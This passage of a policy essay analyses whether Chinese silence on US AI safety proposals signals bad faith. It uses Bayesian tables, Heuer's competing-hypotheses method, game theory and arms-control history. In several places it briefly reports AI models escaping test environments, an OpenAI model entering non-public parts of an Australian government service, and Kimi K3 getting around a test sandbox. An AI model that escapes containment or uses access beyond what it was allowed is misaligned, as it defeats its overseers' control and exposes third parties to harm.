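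Curbs that stopped only foreigners from downloading Chinese models would be consistent with a worry about who has the models, or a wish to keep a commercial or military advantage. They would not show that China's leaders fear losing control of AI, because a model that foreigners cannot download can still escape from a data centre in Hangzhou. A Chinese criminal could also still misuse it. Such curbs would also be hard to reconcile with the technology sharing that Li Qiang promised in November.

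Some companies have already limited their models' abilities or restricted access to them. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the stronger version of its latest flagship model closed. At Wuzhen, DeepSeek engineer Gao Xi said that colleagues were restricting some abilities of open models (赵, 2026, *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*). Officials may have encouraged this, but companies also ordinarily want to avoid scandals or charge for their best models.

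### Two reasons to doubt this evidence

One objection is that Beijing writes about catastrophic risk mainly to impress foreigners. The 2026 framework includes a complete English translation, and the committee presents the series as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Foreign readers also tend to pick out the parts they like. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a list of encouraging Chinese statements compiled by an American group that wants an international agreement on AI, so it cannot show how typical those statements are.

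Documents written for Chinese readers help test whether the concern is sincere. Chen wrote for a Chinese cybersecurity magazine and put political security first, which supports the objection. But AI Safety in China found references to AI safety in high-level plans for public safety and emergencies, which are of little use as foreign propaganda. CAICT's report describes loss of control as a real possibility but tells Chinese policymakers that other things are more urgent. So the concern is probably sincere but weaker than the English-language documents suggest.

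The other objection, that Chinese controls protect the party rather than the public, has considerable merit. China Daily's summary of what the researcher Wang Yingchun thought the 2025 framework should protect listed national security first, then social stability, then humanity's long-term survival. SCSP asks "whose control?" when Chinese leaders call for human control of AI.

An analyst therefore shouldn't count censorship as restraint. But a government's fear of runaway AI can be both selfish and sincere, because the party couldn't control a system that its own operators couldn't control. The registration system also lets regulators identify developers and stop a release, and they would need to do both to enforce a limit on models' hacking ability.

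### What a different reading predicts

If Chinese officials think a danger is remote, they will probably reject the same limit no matter who proposes it, including the UN or a friendly government. Rewriting the text or announcing it in Beijing would not help. They will probably respond more readily to proposals about dangers they rank high. Analysts told Reuters in July that Beijing's priorities for the AI talks included Mythos and how the US would control the release of future models, so a proposal on hacking should get a faster and fuller answer than one on runaway AI.

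If Chinese officials read the risk differently, their reasons for not responding should dispute the danger. They might say that the evidence comes from artificial tests, or that ordinary safeguards are enough. This explanation fits the September 2026 rebuke to Amodei poorly. The foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" does suggest that he had exaggerated, but most Chinese critics attacked his motives, and the Global Times agreed that losing control of AI was a risk. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

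Their position should also change when the evidence does, and something like this has happened in the documents. In November 2025 CAICT thought loss of control unlikely in the near term. Mythos and the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents followed, and by September the standards committee was describing escapes from test environments as events that had already happened. A government that used scepticism only as an excuse would have had little reason to publish evidence against it. Still, revising a guidance document requires little of Beijing, and it has not yet accepted a limit on its developers that it had earlier refused.

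These incidents mostly involved American models, so Chinese officials could conclude that American companies were careless. An accident with a Chinese model would be harder to dismiss. A mild one happened in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If a Chinese model did serious damage inside China and Beijing still ignored proposals to prevent a repetition, it would be hard to keep believing that its officials just thought the danger was remote.

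## Evidence that separates the explanations

The table below shows how likely each of eight observations would be under each of the five explanations. "Likely" means the observation would occur more often than not if that explanation were the main one, and "unlikely" means it would occur well under half the time. "Uninformative" means the explanation gives no firm reason to expect the observation or to rule it out.

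| Observation | Bad faith | Slow administration | Status | Distrust of motives | Different reading of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: China is just as late on things it wants | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Reasons: officials dispute the danger itself | Uninformative | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Delegates: officials who run AI policy come, with technical staff | Uninformative | Likely | Uninformative | Uninformative | Unlikely |
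| Dropped term: China accepts once Washington removes what it objected to | Unlikely | Uninformative | Uninformative | Likely | Unlikely |
| Another sponsor: China accepts a similar limit from someone else | Unlikely if the text binds, likely if it costs nothing | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Conduct at home: China enforces the limit without promising it abroad | Unlikely | Uninformative | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
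| Counter-proposal: China offers a specific limit that others can check | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Hidden activity: China secretly breaks a limit it has accepted | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Uninformative | Unlikely |

Some of these signs are debatable. McGuire treats the lack of Chinese AI specialists at the 2024 Geneva talks as a sign of bad faith, but he also thinks Beijing uses such talks to get American technology. A government with that aim would have sent its best engineers. The delegates' expertise is therefore better evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the subject than of its honesty.

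Dropping a term from a US proposal tests why China stayed out only if China objected to that term. China still did not join the American declaration on military AI after the State Department dropped its nuclear item in November 2023. But Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reports that Bonnie Jenkins said the department had removed the item so that it would not be a "stumbling block" for states in general. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the same outlet that China often objects to the word "responsible", which it considers politically charged, and that China wanted to counterbalance American efforts to set standards. The objection to "responsible" can't fully explain why China stayed out, because China had endorsed the Dutch and South Korean call for "responsible" military AI in February 2023.

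Hidden activity is the best sign of bad faith, but a state may also cheat because it distrusts the other side. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Ken Alibek, who helped run it, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were doing the same. An analyst who discovered a programme like this would also want to know what its managers believed about the other side. Failing to discover one is much weaker evidence, since its managers would be trying to hide it.

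### Heuer's matrix

The table is a small version of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst lists all the plausible explanations and important evidence, then marks in a grid how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst works through the grid one piece of evidence at a time, instead of building a case for a favourite explanation, and sets aside evidence that fits every explanation. Heuer compares such evidence to a patient's high temperature, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but not what the illness is.

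The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Heuer's last steps are to check whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful pieces of evidence, and to write down which future events would change it.

Intelligence services taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for years before anyone tested it much. In an early experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues gave 24 people evidence about a real explosion on an American battleship (*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, 2008). ACH reduced participants' tendency to favour evidence for a view they already held, but only among those with no experience as analysts.

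Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami's *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) tested 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom had just been trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes. They were given figures on how common various traits were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answers. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate.

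Dhami et al. (2019) found that the analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to what analysts of China work with. ACH did not help participants give logically consistent probabilities.

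One likely reason is that ACH encourages people to count contradictions without weighing them. Suppose one piece of evidence is ten times less likely under bad faith than under slow administration, and two others are each 1.5 times less likely under slow administration than under bad faith. Slow administration has two contradictions and bad faith has only one. But the two weaker items together favour bad faith by only 2.25 to 1 (1.5 × 1.5), so all the evidence combined favours slow administration by more than 4 to 1. Counting also ignores how probable each explanation was to begin with, and people can count the same fact twice if two items have a common cause.

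ACH may still be useful despite these trials. The researchers mostly supplied the hypotheses, so they did not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. That may be its main benefit for someone who has only considered bad faith.

Other methods did improve accuracy. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then combined several analysts' estimates, which cut the average error by 61%. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes training in probability that took less than an hour and improved forecasts of world events by 6 to 11% over a four-year series of tournaments. An office that follows China could therefore use a grid to decide what to look for, ask several people for separate probabilities, and average them.

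### A signature after the silence

We can put numbers on one row of the table using the example of the unanswered American proposal, where the probability of bad faith was 35% after three months of silence. Suppose China then signs a similar text from another sponsor. The chance of this is 0.3 if the main cause of the silence is slow administration, 0.8 if it is status, 0.6 if it is distrust and 0.2 if it is a different reading of the risk. If the main cause is bad faith, the chance is 0.1 for a binding text with inspections that would expose a secret programme, and 0.6 for a text that China could sign or ignore without consequence.

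| Main cause | After the silence | Chance of signing | After signing a binding text | After signing a costless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | 35% | 0.1 if binding, 0.6 if costless | 11% | 43% |
| Slow administration | 18% | 0.3 | 17% | 11% |
| Status | 8% | 0.8 | 20% | 13% |
| Distrust of American motives | 21% | 0.6 | 40% | 26% |
| Different reading of the risk | 18% | 0.2 | 12% | 7% |

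Signing a binding text lowers the probability of bad faith, while signing a non-binding one raises it. The four innocent explanations give an average chance of signing of about 0.43, weighted by how probable each was after the silence, and a signature counts against bad faith only if a government acting in bad faith would sign less often than that. Such a government rarely signs the binding text, because it would interfere with its plans. It has more reason to sign the non-binding text, which improves its reputation without constraining it, whereas a government with slow ministries, or one that thinks the danger is remote, often doesn't get round to signing.

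Refusals would have the opposite effect. Declining the binding text would raise the probability of bad faith to 46%, and declining the one that requires nothing of China would lower it to 27%. The reason is the same as for an unanswered request for an official's name.

The 43% is only a rough figure, because the example assumes that sincere governments are no more willing to sign a non-binding text than a binding one, when in practice they probably are. If their chances of signing rose to 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the probability of bad faith would end at 33%, almost where it started. So signing a non-binding text is usually close to uninformative, and can slightly raise or lower the probability of bad faith.

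### Human control of nuclear weapons

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is the best real case to practise on, because China's answer changed while the subject stayed the same. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then US National Security Adviser, announced that Washington would seek a global accord barring AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

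#### November 2023

Just before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on November 15, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge and set up no formal talks on the subject, though American officials said Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

An analyst could have concluded that China was not yet ready to make the promise, but could have learned very little about why. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggested several reasons. The two governments had hardly ever discussed military AI directly. China may also have discounted the idea because a rival proposed it. And the United States had already bound itself in 2022, so it had nothing new to give in return. A unilateral step can therefore make a joint promise harder to get, because the other side would receive nothing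 extra for agreeing.

Lawfare pointed out that other governments besides China must have been uneasy about the nuclear sentence in the American declaration, since Washington removed it. If several countries hesitate, one country's reluctance is weaker evidence about its character.

#### May and June 2024

The Japan Times (2024) reported that on May 2 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the statements that the United States, Britain and France had made. China did not do so in the following weeks. If anything, the delay was slight evidence against bad faith, because China could have made an insincere statement without giving anything up. It may have seemed more damning than the earlier failure, though, because Dean was asking for only a sentence.

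Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American side in Geneva, said at a public event on June 24 that China had not agreed to the principle "to date" (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*, 2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the Geneva talks, but Chhabra did not say that in his answer. Reuters later reported that the talks were not thought to have touched on decisions about nuclear weapons (carried in VOV World, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, 2024).

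Chhabra's other remarks partly support the idea that the two countries see the risk differently. He said that unofficial meetings of experts had found little overlap in what each side considered dangerous, and that Americans sometimes heard that the West was in a position to worry about safety while others concentrated on using AI. He was talking about AI in general, though. At the same event, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell was more hopeful about nuclear command in particular. He said that both countries understood some of the problems AI could cause there, and that China might be willing to discuss nuclear issues other than the size of its arsenal.

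#### September 2024

On September 10, China did not endorse the Seoul text on military AI, which called for human control over nuclear weapons. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) made this sound like a decision to keep open the option of giving AI control of nuclear weapons, although the text was non-binding.

China's refusal to endorse the Seoul text was the strongest evidence so far that it objected to the content. Washington had not written the text, so neither concern for status nor distrust of American motives easily explained the refusal. An analyst could reasonably have given somewhat more weight to the possibility that China saw the risk differently, or that it had a military objection to the text's broad wording. But it would have been wrong to predict that China would never accept the principle, because it did so less than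 ten weeks later.

#### November 2024

Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on November 16. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024), this was China's first such statement. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) printed the two official accounts together. They have nearly the same sentence on nuclear weapons, but only the American one includes a statement that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

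Xi criticised American export controls at the same meeting, and Biden defended them, so the dispute over chips did not prevent this agreement either.

### What changed China's answer

Reporters asked Sullivan that evening whether China's position had changed since Seoul, and how. "I can't speak to their decision-making," he replied, according to the White House transcript. When a reporter tried again, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," the site of the 2023 summit. "We had this agreement today." The Chinese foreign ministry also gave no reason for the change in its account of the meeting.

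A year later, Sullivan (2026) added in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence had taken "more than a year of negotiation". He blamed Chinese scepticism towards American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia's opposition to similar language in multilateral bodies. Talking to Washington on this subject would show a difference between Moscow and Beijing.

If he is right about the length of the negotiation, the two governments were already discussing the promise at or before the 2023 summit. Dean's appeal, Chhabra's remark and the Seoul summit would then all have taken place while diplomats were working on an answer. Outsiders who saw a year of refusal would have been seeing only the public part of the negotiation. Chhabra's "to date" was a small hint of this that the newspaper report left out.

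Sullivan's account is limited as evidence because he was on the American side and had an interest in making a short sentence look like a hard-won achievement. But he also named a cause that is not among the five explanations, China's wish not to embarrass a partner. An analyst choosing only among the five would probably have attributed Russia's influence to distrust or status, so Heuer's advice to keep looking for missing hypotheses would have been useful here.

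It is also hard to say which change mattered most, because several explanations fit what happened. The wording was narrower and the setting more equal, but Trump had also won the US election, so Xi might have wanted to settle something with Biden before Biden left office. Or the summit might have given slow ministries a deadline.

### Why the pledge proves little about compliance

Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. If neither country planned to do this, both could keep the promise without changing anything, so years of apparent compliance would show only that neither had wanted to break it.

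The statement's wording is also loose. An officer with three minutes to approve a strike that software recommended would still formally count as a human in control of the decision. The statement doesn't cover the software that detects an attack or picks the targets. It provides for no inspections, and neither China nor the United States is likely to let foreigners examine its nuclear command system. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an AI that launches weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one.

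On November 20, 2026, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which are very different limits. The sentence on AI that Xinhua attributed to Xi does not mention armed forces. An analyst should wait for a Chinese official to confirm the military part before counting it as an agreement, let alone as evidence of restraint.

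### Nuclear testing, 1992 to 1996

China took much longer to match American restraint on nuclear tests. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that stopped American tests for nine months. The law allowed up to 15 tests after that pause and banned testing after September 30, 1996, unless another country tested after that date. President Bill Clinton extended the pause in July 1993, so the United States never carried out any of the 15 tests.

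China tested a nuclear weapon on October 5, 1993, and six more between then and the end of July 1996. An analyst could have concluded with some confidence that Beijing would not copy the American pause in testing. But on the day of the 1993 test, the Chinese government said it would work for a complete test ban by 1996. This statement was more informative than the test because it gave outsiders a date for checking whether Beijing had meant it.

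China kept to the date. In June 1996 it announced that it would test once more before September and then stop. It carried out that test on July 29, began a moratorium the next day, and signed the comprehensive test ban on September 24, the day the treaty opened for signature.

Its negotiators' behavior had largely fit the table's predictions for a government with real but limited objections. They wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as for digging canals, and gave it up in June 1996 in return for a promise to review the question after ten years. They also wanted to make inspections hard to order, and the final treaty requires 30 votes from a 51-member council to approve one. The objections got fewer as the deadline approached, and Beijing did not invent new ones.

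France's nuclear tests make China's continued testing look less sinister. France paused its tests in 1992, resumed them in September 1995 and carried out six before stopping for good in January 1996. Few people thought that France was trying to trick the United States into disarming. Both France and China apparently wanted to finish their test programmes before a ban took effect.

#### Pressure, image or learning

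Foreign pressure is one possible reason China stopped nuclear testing. Japan froze most of its grant aid to China in August 1995 in response to the tests. China tested twice more the next year, so the pressure did not work quickly. The grants were also small compared with Japan's loans, which continued.

Alastair Iain Johnston puts more weight on image, arguing that Chinese leaders did not want to stand with the few states blocking a treaty most of the world wanted. The timing fits this view, since China dropped its demand for an exception for peaceful explosions when it had almost no support left. When the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. But the explanation assumes that China gave up something by accepting the treaty. If its weapons designers had already got most of what they needed from the last tests, concern for image explains much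 less of the decision.

Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) examines how China came to accept limits on its nuclear and missile exports. Medeiros gives American diplomacy, including sanctions and incentives, a central role. He also describes how Chinese officials gradually came to see the spread of these weapons as a danger to China and built up the expertise to control exports. His evidence for pressure may not apply to nuclear tests, because Washington could punish a Chinese company for a sale much more easily than it could punish the government for a test on its own territory.

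Learning is the hardest of the three explanations to confirm for nuclear testing. It implies that Chinese officials would have wanted a ban even without outside scrutiny, but they were always under scrutiny. The foreign ministry set up a separate arms control department only in 1997, after China had signed the test ban treaty, so its expertise may have been partly a result of the negotiations. The most plausible account combines the causes. China's test schedule probably explains why it did not stop testing in 1993, and concern for its image helps explain why it did not ask for a few more years in 1996.

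Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it is not in force. In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. Beijing denied it, and the head of the organisation that monitors the treaty said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a test at that time. The stations could have missed a very small explosion, so their readings don't settle the dispute. But they do give the two governments evidence to argue over, and nobody has comparable readings for the promise about AI and nuclear weapons.

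## Making offers whose answers can be read

A proposer can remove some innocent reasons for silence in advance. Each feature in the table makes an innocent explanation less plausible if no answer comes, though none rules it out.

| Feature of the offer | Innocent explanation it weakens | Cost to the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice before any announcement | Status | No public credit, and complaints about secrecy if the offer leaks |
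| A named contact on each side | Slow administration | US departments must first agree on who is in charge |
| A date that Chinese ministries can meet | Slow administration | Months of waiting |
| A cheap first step | Distrust, different reading of the risk | An insincere government can afford to accept too |
| Permission to answer in parallel words | Status | Later disputes about what each side agreed to |
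| No unrelated demands | Distrust | Less leverage on other subjects |

The AI talks in 2026 took 18 weeks to start, so a realistic deadline for similar talks would be about four months, not the four to eight weeks Bessent suggested. Washington could also ask Beijing to choose the date. A ministry that can't answer yet can usually say when it will, and missing its own deadline would be harder to explain than missing Washington's.

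Beijing should name its own contact too, since several ministries can claim responsibility for the subject and Americans may approach the wrong one. Washington would also have to choose a contact, either the Treasury, which led the September talks, or the White House and State Department officials who went to Geneva.

A first step that gives up little can be worth taking even if the other side is insincere. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued in July that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials would presumably learn something about US advances and vulnerabilities too.

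But making an offer easier to answer also makes a reply less informative. In the earlier example, innocent governments left a proposal unanswered 71% of the time and bad-faith governments 90% of the time. Suppose a better-designed offer cuts these figures to 30% and 60%. Silence would then raise the probability of bad faith from 30% to 46%, compared with 35% in the earlier example. A reply would lower it only to 20%, compared with 13% before, because more bad-faith governments would now reply. The proposer therefore needs a second step that a bad-faith government would find harder to take. After agreeing on a way to report AI accidents, for example, each government could describe a past accident involving a model from its own country.

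### Repeated offers and Osgood's plan

Repeating an unanswered offer is most useful if the proposer changes one thing at a time, for example by making the same offer in private instead of in public. If Washington changed the terms, the channel and the date all at once, an acceptance would be welcome but would reveal little about why China had not answered before.

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a fuller plan for repeated steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction". It goes roughly like this:

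1. One government announces that it is starting a series of steps to reduce tension, and explains why.
2. It announces each step in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites the other side to respond in some way of its own choosing.
3. It makes the steps easy to verify, and keeps enough military strength to defend itself if the other side takes advantage.
4. It continues for a while even if nothing comes back.
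5. It takes larger steps if the other side responds, and answers any attack or encroachment firmly.

Unlike a conditional offer, Osgood's plan begins with steps that don't depend on an answer. This gives a suspicious government time to see whether the proposer does what it announced. It also gives slow ministries several chances to respond. They can choose the form of their response, so they don't have to appear to be obeying anyone.

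The best-known evidence is from 1963, when President Kennedy announced on June 10 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. Five days later Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev welcomed it and said he was stopping production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline on June 20, and on August 5 they and Britain signed the treaty banning all but underground tests. Amitai Etzioni traced this sequence in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) and thought it broadly supported the idea of unilateral steps.

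The events of 1963 show that rapid reciprocity can accompany announced steps, but not how much of it those steps caused. Khrushchev had agreed to host test-ban talks before Kennedy spoke, and the Cuban missile crisis the previous October had frightened both governments. Neither country had tested in the atmosphere since December 1962, so Kennedy's step required little immediate sacrifice. The Soviet Union may also have been about to phase out the bombers anyway.

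A later Soviet attempt went worse. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, that verification was inadequate and that America still needed to test. Gorbachev extended the pause several times, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The administration had been open about wanting to keep testing, and by the end of that year it had signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. A Soviet analyst would therefore have been wrong to treat more than 18 months of American refusal as proof of bad faith.

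### When one side misreads the other

Osgood wanted the first government to continue for a while even if the other side did not respond. A stricter policy would match whatever the other side did last. Game theorists study this choice with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Axelrod (2000) describes a strategy called tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

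Tit-for-tat goes wrong when players make mistakes. Suppose the United States and China are both restraining themselves, and Washington misreads a Chinese step as racing ahead. Washington races in the next round, while Beijing, which has seen only American restraint so far, still restrains itself. In the round after that, Beijing copies the American racing and Washington copies the Chinese restraint. They keep taking turns racing until another mistake, which may restore mutual restraint or leave both racing. Over a long enough game, each side restrains itself only half the time, even if mistakes are rare.

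Forgiveness helps a lot. The table shows how often each side would cooperate in the long run if both used the same strategy.

| Strategy | 1% of moves misread | 10% of moves misread |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% |
| Forgives one apparent defection in ten | 92% | 68% |
| Forgives one apparent defection in three | 98% | 86% |

These figures come from two probabilities, the chance e of misreading a move and the chance g of forgiving an apparent defection. A player cooperates with probability 1 − e(1 − g) after real cooperation and g + e(1 − g) after a real defection. The long-run cooperation rate is the one that stays the same from one round to the next.

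Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared two ways of helping tit-for-tat cope with mistakes, using tournaments and "ecological" simulations in which high-scoring strategies become more common. A generous version, which sometimes leaves a defection unpunished, was highly effective against players that had not adapted to mistakes. A contrite version was even more effective against players that had adapted. If a contrite player defects by accident, it accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, and both players then return to cooperation. Persistent defectors can't exploit this strategy. A third strategy, Pavlov, which changes its move after a bad result, was not robust.

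Wu and Axelrod's ranking doesn't fully apply to Chinese silence. They studied errors in carrying out a choice, where the player who makes the error can know it. When Washington misreads a slow reply as a refusal, Beijing has made no error, so it has nothing to be contrite about and will see any American retaliation as unprovoked. Generosity still works in that case, because it doesn't require anyone to know who was at fault.

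Contrition is appropriate when the mistake is one's own. Suppose a US department announced a new restriction on the day talks opened because nobody had checked the calendar, and China cancelled a session in response. Washington could explain what happened and accept the cancellation.

If a government forgives one defection in three, an opponent that always races would get its restraint a third of the time and give none in return. That is tolerable if the restraint consists of sharing test results, but not if it means stopping work on the most capable models.

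### When to act on distrust

A simple rule can take account of these stakes. Let p be the probability of bad faith, D the cost of wrongly distrusting a sincere government, and T the cost of wrongly trusting an insincere one. The expected cost of distrust is (1 − p)D and the expected cost of trust is pT. Distrust is the cheaper policy when pT is larger than (1 − p)D, which means when

p > D/(D + T)

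The table applies this to two proposals that China has left unanswered for three months. In the earlier example, the silence raised the probability of bad faith from 30% to 35%. The costs are illustrative.

| | Information exchange | Halt in development |
|---|---|---|
| What wrong distrust loses | Warnings about accidents: 4 | A chance to make AI safer: 10 |
| What wrong trust loses | Some technical details: 1 | Much of the American lead: 40 |
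| Act on distrust above | 80% | 20% |
| Sensible action at 35% | Keep the offer open | Don't halt alone |

Washington should therefore keep the exchange open but refuse to halt alone. The silence didn't change either decision, because both were already right when the probability was 30%.

A halt would be risky even without bad faith, because a government that sincerely thinks the danger is remote might also keep building, and the American lead would shrink just as fast. In the worked example, the probability that China sees the danger as remote was 18% after the silence. Adding that to the probability of bad faith gives at least a 53% chance that China would keep building.

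People who agree about China can still disagree about what to do because they put different values on D and T. Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Someone who took that literally might set T at 1,000, which would lower the threshold for distrusting a halt to about 1%. Someone who thought an unrestrained race would probably end in humans losing control of AI might set D at 60, which would raise the threshold to 60%. Neither person would learn much that was useful from another month of Chinese silence.

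The proposer can also change T. If inspectors could detect cheating within a month, the United States might lose 5 units instead of 40 before ending its halt. The threshold would rise from 20% to 67%. Verification can therefore make a risky offer reasonable even if trust doesn't increase.

### The incident channel

The incident channel is a good example of a first step that requires little commitment. Bessent proposed it on September 20 as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press. Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented it as a line of communication, not as anything like a treaty. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The two governments later announced the agreement in similar words. Tsinghua's Sun Chenghao said the mechanism did not require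 strategic trust, only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

China accepted within six days, as one would expect if these features work. But the promise was easy to make, so it is little evidence of whether China is acting in bad faith. How China uses the channel will be better evidence, but only if the two governments first agree on how it works.

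The two governments don't seem to have got far in working out the details of the notification process. On October 3, a week after they announced the agreement, Brown reported that Bessent "plans to propose" such a process and thought Beijing would agree (*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). Bessent may have meant the detailed procedure, or he may have given the interview before the announcement. As of November 17, public statements still did not explain what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

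Two incidents from 2026 show how hard it will be to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents. OpenAI said that in June, during an internal exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. The two governments would have to agree on whether Washington must tell Beijing about an incident like this, in which the victim was a third country. In the other case, which Brown mentions, the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Although an American company received the data, Beijing might not want to explain to Washington what they contained. If China reported neither kind of incident, an analyst couldn't tell whether it was concealing them or honestly disagreed about what had to be reported.

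A vague threshold is also dangerous. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Staffing matters because, as Lim and Kok note, earlier lines between the two countries have a patchy record. A channel between governments also depends on companies, whose engineers will usually be the first to notice a model behaving strangely. Manoj Harjani of RSIS told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector involvement. If a Chinese developer took a week to tell its regulator about an accident, Beijing's warning would be late even if its officials were sincere.

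#### Agreed reply times

A missed answer is much more informative if both sides have agreed when it is due. European states have such a rule for unusual troop movements. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency, a state asked to explain such movements must reply within 48 hours. Ukraine sent Russia a request on February 11, 2022, got no answer in time, and then called for a meeting of all the participating states. Russia invaded on February 24. The troops on the border were much stronger evidence of its plans than the missed reply, but because of the deadline the reply was clearly late, and Russia could not plausibly say it needed more time.

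The incident channel could have several deadlines, because different failures have different meanings.

| Time after a warning | What is due | What a missed deadline suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | An acknowledgement from a duty officer | A technical fault or poor staffing |
| 24 hours | A statement on whether the government was involved | Ministries that disagree, or leaders who are keeping their options open |
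| 7 days | The main technical facts | Concealment, especially if the earlier replies came on time |

Meeting the first deadline would show that the line works and that officials are available, which would remove the usual excuses for later silence. It would reveal almost nothing about China's intentions.

The seven-day deadline is the main test of good faith. Suppose sincere governments would miss it 20% of the time and bad-faith governments 70% of the time. One missed deadline would raise the probability of bad faith from 30% to 60%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 84%. Each missed deadline would be much stronger evidence than an unanswered proposal in the earlier example, where five independent silences raised the probability only to 56%.

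Regular practice would make the figures more trustworthy. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. Monthly test messages would help build that habit and would show how often each side is late when nothing is at stake. If a government answered eleven drills on time and then went quiet during a real accident, its silence would be hard to explain as ordinary delay.

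Washington would have to accept the same deadlines. American officials might not want to describe an accident at a US laboratory to a rival within a week. Their own missed replies would also count against them.

#### Did the November exchange take place?

The two governments had promised another exchange in or before November, and it is unclear whether they held one. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two sides had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US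 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that his plan for the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a November 23 discussion of how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel, but the notice doesn't mention a completed round.

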